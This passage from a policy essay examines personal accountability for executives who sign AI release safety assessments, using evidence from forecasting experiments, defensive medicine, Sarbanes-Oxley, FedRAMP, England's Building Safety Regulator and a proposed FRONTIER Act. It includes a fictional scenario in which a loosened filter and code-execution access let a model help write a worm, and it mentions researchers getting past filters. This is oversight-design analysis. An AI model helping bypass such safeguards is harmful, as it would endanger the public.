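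All volunteers in the main experiment received the same training. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers, who worked alone or in teams, to one of three kinds of accountability. The outcome group received scores for accuracy. The process group received scores for how they worked. Half of those scores came from measures such as how often they updated a forecast and how many links they included, and half came from trained readers who rated their written reasons. The hybrid group received both.

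The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. Someone who gives a 75% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.125. The table gives the error of each group's average forecast and how often a reader changed a forecast after seeing a group member's reasons.

| Accountability | Error | Readers who changed their forecast |
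|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Hybrid | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Process accountability produced the least accurate forecasts, and the gap grew over the season. The differences among individual forecasters were smaller, about 0.018 between the process and outcome groups, and only just significant. But people in the process group wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers changed a forecast in response to anyone's explanation, the forecast became more accurate 85% of the time.

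A separate comparison suggested that any accountability was better than none. Forecasters who answered to nobody had an error of 0.411, against 0.282 for a similar group that answered for outcomes. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers recruited its participants differently from the main experiment's and gave the unaccountable forecasters no training or feedback. Training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since another group that answered for outcomes without the full training did just as well.

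Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a better set of process rules might have changed the result. Other experiments suggest the type of task matters too. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability consistently helped when each clue contributed to the answer separately, but this advantage did not extend to more complex tasks, where the clues have to be read in combination. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2017) found no benefit from asking people to justify how they judged. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability*, a 2017 dissertation, reports that accountability in general did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes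 made it worse.

In AI releases, clues often make sense only in combination. At the fictional developer, a looser filter and permission for the model to run code on other computers might each be harmless alone, but together they could let the model spread a worm. A signer who has to justify each change separately could explain both well and still miss the danger.

The forecasting experiment doesn't show that the law should punish signers for bad outcomes. Members of the outcome group learned from about three answers a month, and the only penalty for a wrong forecast was a worse score. A signer would see disasters too rarely to learn from them. If she approved six major releases a year, each with a 0.5% chance of disaster, she would wait 33 years on average for the first one.

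She could learn from predictions that can be checked sooner. Before each release, for example, she could estimate how many times outside researchers will get past the filter in the first month. The company could score her on the accuracy of her estimates, while a regulator judged her on the care she took. The hybrid group's results suggest that people can cope with both kinds of accountability at once.

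### Choosing the second-best option

Economists and psychologists call a decision defensive when someone believes one option is best for the organisation but picks another to protect herself. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A.*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. The average was 2.5, and four in five managers reported at least one. For 17% of managers, at least half of the ten were defensive.

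These figures are self-reported, and the managers who took part may differ from the rest. Invitations were passed down from boss to subordinate, and anyone could fail to forward them. The researchers estimate that 1,500 to 2,700 of about 20,000 managers received one. They think the true rate is higher, because bosses who feared embarrassing answers had a reason not to forward the email and because people tend to underreport such behaviour. This is plausible, but the survey can't confirm it.

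About 35% of the managers' examples involved avoiding conflict, and 19% involved giving in to pressure from above. One manager kept a senior colleague who was damaging the team because moving him would have caused a row. Parts of the service stalled for 16 months and staff began to leave. Another manager passed over a better outside candidate because superiors wanted the internal one. Few managers regarded legal consequences as an important reason.

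At an AI developer, both motives could easily lead to an approval. A signer who fears her boss most protects herself by signing, although the usual worry about personal liability is that fear will make signers refuse too much. Legal exposure could partly offset the pressure to launch in her case, but it would make excessive refusals more likely from a signer whose colleagues already expect her to block everything.

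Artinger and colleagues also asked how each manager's team dealt with failure, for instance whether someone who made an error would be wise to hide it. Managers in more forgiving teams reported fewer defensive decisions, with a correlation of −0.31. All the factors in the survey together explained only about 13% of the variation, and a survey taken at one moment can't show whether blame causes defensiveness. Still, an indemnity alone probably won't get a developer candid decisions, because it does nothing about conflict with colleagues.

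### Doctors whose patients could not sue

Medicine offers better evidence on liability itself. In an American survey cited by Artinger and colleagues, 93% of doctors said they practised some form of defensive medicine, such as ordering scans that patients didn't need. But these self-reports can't show how much less care doctors would provide without the threat of lawsuits.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used the US military health system to test the effect of immunity from lawsuits more directly. Active-duty members of the armed forces could not sue for negligent treatment by military doctors on a base, but they could sue if the system sent them to a civilian hospital. The study compared active-duty patients on and off base, and used family members and retirees, who could sue in either place, to account for other differences between the hospitals. It also followed what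 happened when base hospitals closed and active-duty patients moved to places where they could sue.

*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (NBER, 2018) describes a study of records covering nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. When patients could not sue, spending on hospital inpatients was about 5% lower and the amount of diagnostic testing was 22% lower. The researchers found no sign that these patients died or returned to hospital more often, although they call the spending evidence suggestive and the health results less than conclusive.

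Military doctors mostly earn salaries, so they may respond differently from doctors who are paid for each service. Active-duty patients are also healthier than most people, which could make extra tests less useful for them.

Military doctors are federal employees, so the government pays any damages even when a patient can sue. A claim can still lead to an investigation and a mark on the doctor's professional record. The study therefore partly measures how scrutiny affects people who would never have to pay damages. This suggests that a law could protect someone who signs an AI safety assessment from damages without removing all her reasons to be careful, as long as someone still investigated her decisions.

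Evidence from emergency departments points in the same direction but is weaker. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that American hospitals admitted more of their low-risk chest pain patients where malpractice claims were more common. Admission and claims rates both fell between 2008 and 2017, so something else, such as changing medical practice, could explain part of the link.

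If testing is 22% lower without lawsuits, it is about 28% higher with them. If each of the 300 smaller changes at the fictional developer takes two days to test, the same response would add about 170 days of testing a year. In hospitals the extra tests seem to have done little for patients, but American doctors already order a lot of tests. An AI developer may be testing too little, in which case some of those 170 days would be useful, especially for testing changes that weaken a safeguard.

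### What chief executives' signatures changed

Since 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the United States to certify its financial reports. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or 20 if they did so wilfully. The law is the largest test so far of the kind of signed certification that California considered for AI.

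Shortly before the act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, ordered executives at more than 900 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem (2007) found that share prices barely reacted, whether or not the executives certified on time. Beverly Hirtle (2006) studied just the 42 bank holding companies under the order and found that their shares rose when their chief executives certified. Outsiders find banks hard to value, so a sworn statement may have given investors more information about them. AI developers are at least as hard for outsiders to assess. However, the rise in bank shares shows only that investors felt reassured, not that anyone checked the accounts more carefully.

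Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008) studied the accounts of thousands of American companies from 1987 to 2005. They found that after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, managers relied less on accounting judgments to improve their reported profits. They also found that managers did more of what researchers call real earnings management, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. This also raises reported profits, but the figures are true, so an executive can certify them safely.

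The study can't isolate the effect of the signature. The same act created the new audit regulator and required companies to assess their internal controls, and the collapse of Enron had already frightened many executives. Even so, the shift suggests that a signer who must swear that the test results are complete may prefer a narrower set of tests, or that a company may divide a major release into small changes that need no certificate.

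Prosecutors have also struggled to use the criminal penalty. The first chief executive they charged with false certification was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company with a huge accounting fraud. Several of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but he said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A signer in AI depends even more on specialists, so that defence would often be true.

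### Bankers under the Senior Managers Regime

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, named managers must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. British regulators have evaluated the regime mostly by asking firms about it. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which helps to run the regime, surveyed 120 firms for its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of them reported a positive effect on individual behaviour.

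The survey is weak evidence for such a high figure. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, notes that it covered less than 10% of about 1,500 financial institutions. The firms were also answering their own regulator about a regime it had introduced, and there was no comparison group. DLA Piper's *PRA evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* reports that the evaluation did identify some drawbacks, including less diverse recruitment. Personal exposure can therefore affect who gets the job as well as how they do it, and a study of existing jobholders would not fully capture the effect on recruitment.

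Enforcement has been rare. Sheen, in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years*, counts 34 FCA investigations and one successful action over that period. In that case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The case concerned his own conduct, not his supervision of others. The later fine over TSB's failed computer migration is closer to what an AI signer might face.

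More recently, open FCA investigations have amounted to about 0.02% of all senior manager posts, according to Linklaters' *How likely is it that any given SMF holder is under FCA investigation?* (2025). The law firm adds that the earlier, higher rates may better reflect the risk at large firms, because thousands of small firms joined the regime in late 2019. The FCA has also become more selective across all its enforcement work. It closed 36 operations in 2025/26, down from 81 the year before, and took no further action in 44% of them, according to Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement*.

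These numbers don't give the chance of punishment after a serious failure, which the earlier calculation used, because most senior managers never preside over one. A low number of cases could mean that the threat deters most managers from breaking the rules, or that regulators can't prove fault. The survey and the case count don't show which explanation is right. An AI regulator could get better evidence by measuring behavior before the regime starts, such as how often signers delay a release or ask for more tests, and then introducing the regime at some developers earlier than at others.

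### Security chiefs after Uber and SolarWinds

A company's chief information security officer has perhaps the job most similar to an AI signer's. These officers are technical specialists who answer for software that criminals attack, and other executives often control their budgets. Two American cases made these officers worry about personal liability.

In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating the company over an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, had recently testified before the commission. He arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. The public learned of the breach a year later. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison,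 but the judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Sullivan's crime was covering up the breach, so his case is weak evidence of what happens to an honest signer who makes a bad judgment. It does raise the question of scapegoating, because prosecutors did not charge Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, who had known about the incident.

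The SolarWinds case came closer to punishing someone for his assessment of security. Russian hackers hid malicious code in the company's software updates, which thousands of customers installed before anyone discovered the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, accusing them of misleading investors about how well the company protected itself. The SEC quoted internal messages in which staff described serious weaknesses.

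A judge dismissed most of the claims in July 2024, leaving mainly a fraud claim over a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. Brown paid no penalty, but he had spent two years as a defendant in a federal fraud suit.

The evidence on how other security chiefs reacted comes mostly from surveys by companies that sell them products. One such company, Proofpoint, surveys 1,600 security chiefs each year. In early 2023, a few months after Sullivan's conviction, 62% said they worried about personal liability. In early 2024, a few months after the SEC sued Brown, 66% did. The level is high, but the rise is small, and there is no comparison group of security chiefs who were unaware of the cases. The survey question also measures worry rather than decisions, and worry could lead a security chief to fix more weaknesses, demand better insurance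 or leave the profession.

Someone who faces personal liability could also stop writing down her doubts. California's perjury clause raised the same risk. Security chiefs and their supporters warned the court about this in the SolarWinds case, but nobody seems to have measured whether it happened. After a high-profile prosecution, an AI developer could check whether its decision records contained fewer objections than before, although a drop could also mean that its releases had become safer.

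## Handling more assessments than one person can review

The executive at the fictional developer can spend about 1,000 hours a year reviewing evidence. She spends the rest of her time on meetings, incidents and running a team. A major release takes her 40 hours to review and a smaller change takes 10. Six releases would take 240 hours and 300 smaller changes would take 3,000, which together is 2,240 hours more than she has.

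If she reviewed each change fully, the time left after the releases would cover 76 changes a year. The other 224 would be unreviewed at the end of the year, and clearing them would take almost three more years. If she spread her time evenly instead, she would sign all 300, but each would get about two and a half hours, a quarter of what it needs. So short a review would be a poor defence if a regulator asked whether she had taken reasonable steps over the looser filter.

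Four people working her hours could do all the work, and an AI developer can easily afford them. The main obstacle is that each would see only part of what was changing, so all four might miss two changes that were dangerous only in combination.

### Sorting changes by risk

Tiering means sorting decisions by risk so that only some receive full review. If staff at the fictional developer sent the executive 50 changes a year and released the other 250 after a lighter check, she would need 740 hours a year and have 260 to spare.

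This system relies on staff sorting the changes correctly. If they misclassify 2% of the 250, five risky changes a year go out without a full review. The executive could use her spare time to review 26 of the 250 at random, but she would have only about a 42% chance of finding any of the five. Sampling is more useful for estimating how often staff misclassify changes, and for making them more careful, than for catching a particular mistake.

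The people who do the sorting often want the change released, so they are tempted to say yes when asked "is this low risk?" It is harder to give a biased answer to factual questions, such as whether the change weakens a safeguard, whether it gives the model a new tool or more people access, and whether engineers could undo it within minutes. The looser filter would go to the executive because of the first question alone, but a rewritten greeting would not.

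A reviewer who considers one change at a time misses the combined effect of many small changes, even when asking good questions about each. To address this, Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that limits total further training to about 10% of the computing power used in the original training run. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new safety case, however small the latest step was.

The executive remains accountable for the sorting rule, and the employee who classified a change is accountable for that classification. If the looser filter had gone out as a minor change, the executive couldn't defend herself by saying she never saw it. She would have to explain why her rule allowed that classification and say whether she had ever checked how well the rule worked.

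### Approving changes in advance

Tiering still leaves 250 changes to someone else's judgment. The executive could replace some of that judgment with limits that she sets beforehand, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for each significant change to a device, which works poorly for software that improves with every batch of data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get a plan for future changes approved along with the device. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each.

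Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a plan. First, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. Second, it sets out how it will develop, test and introduce them, including the results a new version must achieve. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks, and the FDA asks it to consider the combined effect of all the changes as well as each one separately.

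In one FDA example, software monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects as many real emergencies. The manufacturer then discovers that the software can predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead. That would be useful to doctors, but the manufacturer can't add it under the plan, because the FDA agreed only to changes that reduce false alarms.

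The executive at the fictional developer might let engineers adjust the filter without asking her, as long as it still blocks 98% of a fixed set of worm requests, the model has gained no new tools since her last full review, and the engineers can restore the old version within ten minutes. If each set of limits took her 40 hours to write, she could write three in her spare time and still check a sample of 14 changes.

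The FDA's method works best when a device has a narrow purpose and the manufacturer can compare its output with a known right answer. A general-purpose model has neither advantage. The filter might block 98% of last year's worm requests but miss requests phrased in a new way, so the limits need an expiry date and someone has to keep updating the test set.

Under the FDA's rules, the manufacturer is responsible for staying within the plan, and it breaks the law if it makes a significant change outside the plan without a new authorisation. The FDA is accountable for having accepted the limits. If an AI developer copied the method internally, no outside body would approve the limits, so the executive would be accountable both for the limits and for whether her engineers kept to them.

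### Signatures beneath the signature

Chief executives of large companies have the same problem with their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act they must personally certify figures that thousands of employees produced, and they may not give someone else a power of attorney to sign for them. They also certify that they have set up controls to make sure important information from the rest of the company reaches them.

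Many companies therefore build a chain of internal certifications. A factory's finance manager signs a statement that its figures are complete and lists any problems she knows about. The division head collects these statements, asks about the problems and signs one for the whole division. The chief financial officer and chief executive receive the divisional statements before signing the only certificates the law requires.

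If the fictional developer did this, three deputies could each review 100 changes. The executive might spend 15 minutes on the deputy's summary of each change and repeat 30 of the reviews herself. Together with the six releases, this would take her 615 hours.

With a chain, the chief executive keeps the legal duty and still faces the act's criminal penalties. An employee who signed an internal statement mainly risks her job, although she can also face charges if she took part in a fraud. In practice the chain can protect the chief executive, because the signed statements are good evidence that the executive believed the figures. Richard Scrushy's acquittal in the HealthSouth case shows how hard it can be to prove otherwise.

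Warnings also get lost on the way up. If an engineer's concern has to pass through three managers, and each passes on 90% of such concerns, more than a quarter never reach the executive. Each manager can have a sensible reason for not passing one on, such as believing that someone has fixed the problem. Attaching the engineer's original words to every statement above hers would help. The executive should also be suspicious of a deputy who reports no problems in 100 changes.

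Research on the effects of Sarbanes-Oxley certification is mostly about top officers, so it offers little evidence on whether signatures from their subordinates improve anything.

### Relying on someone else's review

The US government has a named signer for nearly every computer system it runs. This authorizing official is a senior person at an agency who decides whether to operate a system and accepts the security risk on the agency's behalf. She receives a security plan, an independent assessor's report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. Under guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, she can delegate almost all of the work, but she must make the decision and sign it herself.

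When agencies began moving to cloud services, hundreds of these officials had to review the same few products. The government set up FedRAMP in 2011 so they could share one review instead of each repeating it. The official at each agency would still accept the risk of using a product, but could rely on evidence that someone else had already checked.

*Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) describes how this failed with GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. In early 2020 Melinda Rogers, then the Justice Department's deputy chief information officer, approved it for her department after an outside assessor and her own staff reviewed it. Her approval put GCC High on FedRAMP's public list as a product under review, and other agencies took it as a sign that the product met federal standards.

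FedRAMP's own reviewers were not convinced and asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it travelled between servers, starting with the email service. After three years and 480 hours of review, 12 times what the executive allows for a major release, they still didn't have enough detail on that one service. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023.

A new team tried again in 2024. It finished reviewing only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorised GCC High that December anyway, subject to conditions and with a report warning of unknown risks. According to an internal summary, it did so because refusal would affect the agencies already using GCC High. Microsoft replies that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams and that the company has met the conditions. Rogers,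 who joined Microsoft in 2025, stands by her department's evaluation.

Rogers had the authority to accept the risk only for the Justice Department. The other officials each remained accountable for their own agency, yet many were relying on a judgment Rogers had made about different data and users. By the time FedRAMP's experts reached a view, so many agencies depended on the product that refusing it no longer seemed realistic.

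An executive at an AI developer could reuse most of a June safety case for a model released in September. Reusing a test result is reasonable if the test still applies, for example because someone has checked that the safeguard it tested is unchanged. The executive should not reuse the conclusion that the model is safe enough, because it depended on what the model could do in June and who would have access to it. The developer should also record which later approvals relied on each test, so that the executive knows which decisions to reopen if a test turns out to be faulty.

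### Checks that never stop

FedRAMP was also slow. FedRAMP (2025) acknowledged that authorisations had taken one to two years, and that it had approved little more than 350 services in 13 years. According to FedRAMP's history of the reform, it sped up in the year to September 2025, when it completed 144 authorisations and cleared its backlog.

In March 2025, FedRAMP announced a new process called FedRAMP 20x. Under the old process, a company described its security in long documents that could be out of date before anyone read them. Under 20x, it reports on "Key Security Indicators", which measure results, and much of the evidence comes from automated checks. For a Class C certificate, roughly equivalent to the old "moderate" level, FedRAMP (2026) requires an independent assessment and evidence that the company has validated within the previous seven days.

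FedRAMP ran two pilots before publishing its final rules in June 2026. The first received 26 submissions and had produced 12 authorisations by September 2025. The second ran from November 2025 to March 2026 and received 14 qualifying submissions (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) set opening dates of 3 August for the entry-level Class A and 31 August for Classes B and C.

The AI company Perplexity received the first full Class C certificate around the start of November. K. Sophie Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that there were also seven Class A certificates at that point, plus 12 Class B and about 14 Class C certificates left over from the pilots. OpenAI's ChatGPT held one of the pilot certificates. Nearly 100 more products had started the process, including some from Anthropic. Nobody had a full Class B certificate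 or one in Class D, the level for the most sensitive systems. FedRAMP (2026) was still consulting on a Class D pilot in October.

It is too early to know whether the new process catches more problems than the old one, but it has made clearer who decides. Since May, FedRAMP has called its approvals "certifications" instead of "authorizations". The agency that houses it told Dudley and Burke that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", but to give other agencies the information they need to decide. That leaves each agency's authorizing official accountable, which would be fair if agencies had the staff to study the information. Many don't, as ProPublica notes, and FedRAMP says it operates "with an absolute minimum of support staff".

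Automated checks also need someone to respond to them. In 2025 FedRAMP sent companies urgent messages about a government security directive, but many of the messages never reached the right people because the companies had neglected their inboxes. FedRAMP (2026) has required companies to receive and deal with such messages since January, and it now regularly tests whether they do.

For the executive at the fictional developer, automated checks are most useful on the 250 changes she doesn't review. If a standard set of misuse tests ran after every change, caught four of the five misclassified ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, she would have about 16 more changes to review, which would take 160 hours. Her total would be around 900 hours, within her limit, and one risky change a year would get through instead of five.

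That result depends on the tests finding what the staff missed. If the same team wrote the sorting questions and the misuse tests, both may overlook the same danger, and all five changes could pass. Cloud security is easier to check this way than misuse, because a computer can establish whether a connection is encrypted, but no standard test can rule out a criminal finding a new way to make a model write a worm.

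### When a regulator has to approve everything

After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, England tried to fix a failure of accountability with named people, safety cases and a central regulator. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, each occupied residential block of at least 18 metres or seven storeys has a "principal accountable person", often a company, who must take all reasonable steps to prevent fire from spreading and the structure from failing. This person also prepares a safety case for the building. Anyone can look up the name by postcode.

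The Building Safety Regulator has to assess how well these people do the job. In written evidence to Parliament, it reported 13,075 registered buildings in August 2025, which it aimed to call in for assessment over five years. It had issued its first decisions in January 2025 and had assessed 346 applications by the end of August. At that rate, the whole register would take about 25 years. A freedom-of-information reply quoted by Brocade, a vendor, put the total at 1,012 by May 2026. At the faster pace of those last nine months, the rest would still take about 14 years.

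The regulator refused 268 of the first 346 applications. Some accountable persons had not assessed the risks properly, and a few had not considered structural failure at all. The regulator had deliberately started with the tallest blocks and those with dangerous cladding or other risk factors, so the refusal rate may be lower for other buildings. Even so, being publicly named and legally responsible had not been enough to make these owners do the required work before someone checked it.

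The worst delays affected construction. Since October 2023, the regulator has had to approve the plans for major work on one of these buildings before the work can start. This stage is called gateway 2, and its legal time limit for a new building is 12 weeks. By 2025, some applicants were waiting more than 40 weeks, according to *House of Lords Committee publishes report on better regulation for high-risk buildings* (Parry, 2025).

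In the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Chris Griffin-McTiernan, the regulator's deputy director of operations, explained the delays. The regulator received more applications than it had planned for, each took longer, and fewer met the rules. For every application, it spent six weeks assembling a team from several organisations, such as the local council and the fire service, before anyone read the plans. In early 2024 it also inherited 50 half-built or finished projects, without any of the records, from two private inspection firms that had stopped providing the service.

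The regulator had also limited contact between its assessors and the designers. The Grenfell inquiry had criticised building inspectors for acting like consultants to the companies they were supposed to check. The limit protected the assessors' independence, but it meant they couldn't simply phone an architect to clarify something in a document.

Hiring helped slowly, because recruiting someone took six months and their work didn't affect the figures for another three. The regulator went from making about 50 decisions a month in 2024 to 209 in August 2025.

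In June 2025 the government announced new leadership and other reforms for the Building Safety Regulator. An Innovation Unit with its own inspectors and fire engineers began work in August, which avoided the six weeks spent assembling a team. Its target was 13 weeks, one more than the law allows. The regulator also sent bundles of applications to outside engineering firms under its supervision. The May edition of the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives a median of 12 to 14 weeks for decisions on these applications. The regulator became a separate body in early 2026, and in April it introduced a plan to speed up the repair of dangerous outside walls.

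In the Innovation Unit's first year, its median approval time fell from 43 weeks to 22 and its approval rate rose from 39% to 91%, according to Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026). Across all types of work, the Building Safety Regulator made 403 decisions in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 and approved 92% of them. The table compares the regulator's November figures, which cover that period, with its figures for April to June (Building Safety Regulator, 2026), and leaves out hospitals.

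| Type of work | Decisions, 12 weeks to 1 November | Median wait for approval, April to June | Median wait for approval, 12 weeks to 1 November | Open cases, April to June | Open cases, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 22 weeks | 20 weeks | 138 | 183 |
| Repairs to outside walls | 122 | 35 weeks | 32 weeks | 342 | 292 |
| Internal refurbishment | 218 | 28 weeks | 30 weeks | 952 | 1,116 |

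Waits for new buildings are much shorter than in 2025, but still well beyond 12 weeks. Part of the recent rise in open cases comes from a rush to apply before a new levy on 1 October. Applications for higher-risk buildings rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to 6 in October.

The approval rate is harder to interpret. Applicants may have learned what the regulator wants, or the regulator may be giving them more help. It may also have become more lenient under political pressure, and the figures can't rule that out. FPA's *BSR reports on applications progress* explains that the regulator keeps promising applications open past 12 weeks while an account manager helps the applicant supply what is missing. The regulator could have met more of its deadlines by refusing incomplete applications quickly. So neither speed nor the approval rate is a good measure of whether the buildings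 are safe.

Internal refurbishments make up about two-thirds of the 1,687 open cases counted in BCIS's *Latest building control approval application data* (2026). In the 12 weeks to November, 470 new ones arrived and the Building Safety Regulator decided 218. After the queue had formed, two bodies proposed forms of tiering. A House of Lords committee recommended taking smaller works out of the regulator's approval process, according to The Construction Index's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords committee* (2025), and the Chartered Institute of Building suggested that councils or private inspectors could handle some of them.

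Delaying approval can be dangerous. If approval to replace flammable cladding takes 32 weeks, residents live with the fire risk during that time. An AI developer would have the same problem if a change that tightened a filter had to wait behind one that loosened another. The developer should be able to release the tighter filter immediately and have someone review it afterwards, since even a safety fix can have unexpected effects.

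Even after the regulator approves a building, the client, designers and contractors are still responsible for making sure it follows the rules. The regulator is responsible for its own decision and for how long it takes. Someone who signs an AI safety assessment would be in a similar position under a central regulator, and might be tempted to leave the difficult judgments to the regulator.

Buhl and colleagues expect reviewing safety cases to be demanding because each one needs its own judgment, but they note that having only a few developers would make it more manageable. Five companies like the fictional developer would produce 30 major releases and 1,500 smaller changes a year. The Building Safety Regulator now makes about 1,750 gateway 2 decisions a year, and it had nearly 400 people in 2025, including support staff and people with other duties. A central AI regulator that reviewed every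 change would soon have a similar queue.

Reviewing only the 30 releases would be far easier. Even if each review took 480 hours, the time that FedRAMP's first team spent on GCC High, the work would require about ten full-time reviewers. When it reviewed a release, the regulator could also approve limits for later changes, as the FDA does, and leave the signer accountable for everything within those limits. But it would have to hire the reviewers before the duty began, because releases can arrive faster than new staff can be put to work. The building regulator's approvals increased nine months after it decided to recruit, while Anthropic published four system cards in about three months.

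## Outside assessors and the regulator's delegates

A regulator that can't hire enough reviewers can license private assessors, or let some of a company's own employees act on the regulator's behalf. American aviation regulators have relied on company employees for decades, and Congress is considering private assessors for AI. In both systems, someone besides the signer also judges whether a release is safe.

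Suppose an outside assessor reports that the looser filter would help people write computer worms. The report gives the executive at the fictional developer useful information, but it also increases her risk of personal liability, because approving the filter after such a warning could count as recklessness. She may therefore prefer not to ask for an assessment, which is a good reason to make assessments compulsory.

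The accountable person can show a favourable report to a regulator as evidence that she took reasonable steps, and she may check less herself. Suppose she would catch 60% of dangerous changes on her own and an assessor would independently catch 80%. Together they would miss 8%. If she relied on the assessor so much that she caught only 30%, they would miss 14%. A weak assessor could make things worse than having none. If it caught 30% and she stopped checking altogether, 70% of dangerous changes would get through, compared with 40% if she checked alone.

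An outside assessor that can block a release limits the authority of the person named as accountable, who can still refuse a release but can't approve one alone. She should stay accountable for the releases she approves, since the assessor may have raised no objection only because it had seen less than she had.

### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a market in private assessors, called independent verification organisations. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, proposed it on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reports that the bill takes up part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

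A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the assessors. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, how it would prescribe fixes and how it would keep up with the technology. The checks would depend on a developer's size over the previous three years:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
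|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

A developer has to exceed both amounts, so one that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would not need a licensed assessor, however dangerous its models were.

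The yearly audit would be useful to a signer because the auditor would have to assess how the company designates and empowers the senior people responsible for its safety framework. A company that named a safety officer but let the chief executive overrule her would have to explain that to the auditor. The lead auditor would sign the report, and the audit fee could not depend on the result.

The ongoing assessment is harder because an assessor would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The signer has to make the same judgment. This test also allows a lot of risk when the benefits are large. In the earlier example, the limit for a release worth $100 million was a 0.5% chance of harm. For a release worth $10 billion with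 the same possible harm, it would be 50%.

A very large developer would choose its own assessor, and presumably pay it. The bill leaves assessors' conflicts of interest mostly to later regulations. The developer would have to give the assessor unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the assessor would report any material limits on its access. The assessor would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't ask for a softer draft first.

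After a critical report, the developer would have 14 days to say what it was doing about the recommended fixes. The assessor would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether that was enough, and the government would receive both sides' views within 30 days of the report. The fictional developer would make about 25 smaller changes in that time, and the procedure would not stop it from releasing them.

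Developers that refused access or misled the government could be fined up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. Refusing access for 30 days could cost $30 million, far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The assessor can put a disagreement with the developer on record, but the bill sets no express penalty for rejecting a recommended fix. Regulations could make some fixes compulsory.

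The exception is when the assessor determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk. It must then refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The 72 hours start when the assessor makes its determination, not when someone first notices a problem. In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, those two moments were about two months apart.

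Breaking an emergency order could cost a developer $10 million a day. Anyone who wilfully broke one, or directed someone else to, could also face up to ten years in prison. This is the bill's clearest personal threat to a signer, and it is fair because she would know about the order and could obey it.

### When an assessor loses its licence

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence on finding that models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards. To keep the licence, the assessor would have to show that it had reported the fault and recommended adequate fixes, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make them. Suppose the regulator concludes after the worm attack that the looser filter was inadequate:

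| What the assessor did | What the developer did | Does the assessor keep its licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the weakness and recommended a fix that would have worked | Ignored the fix | Yes |
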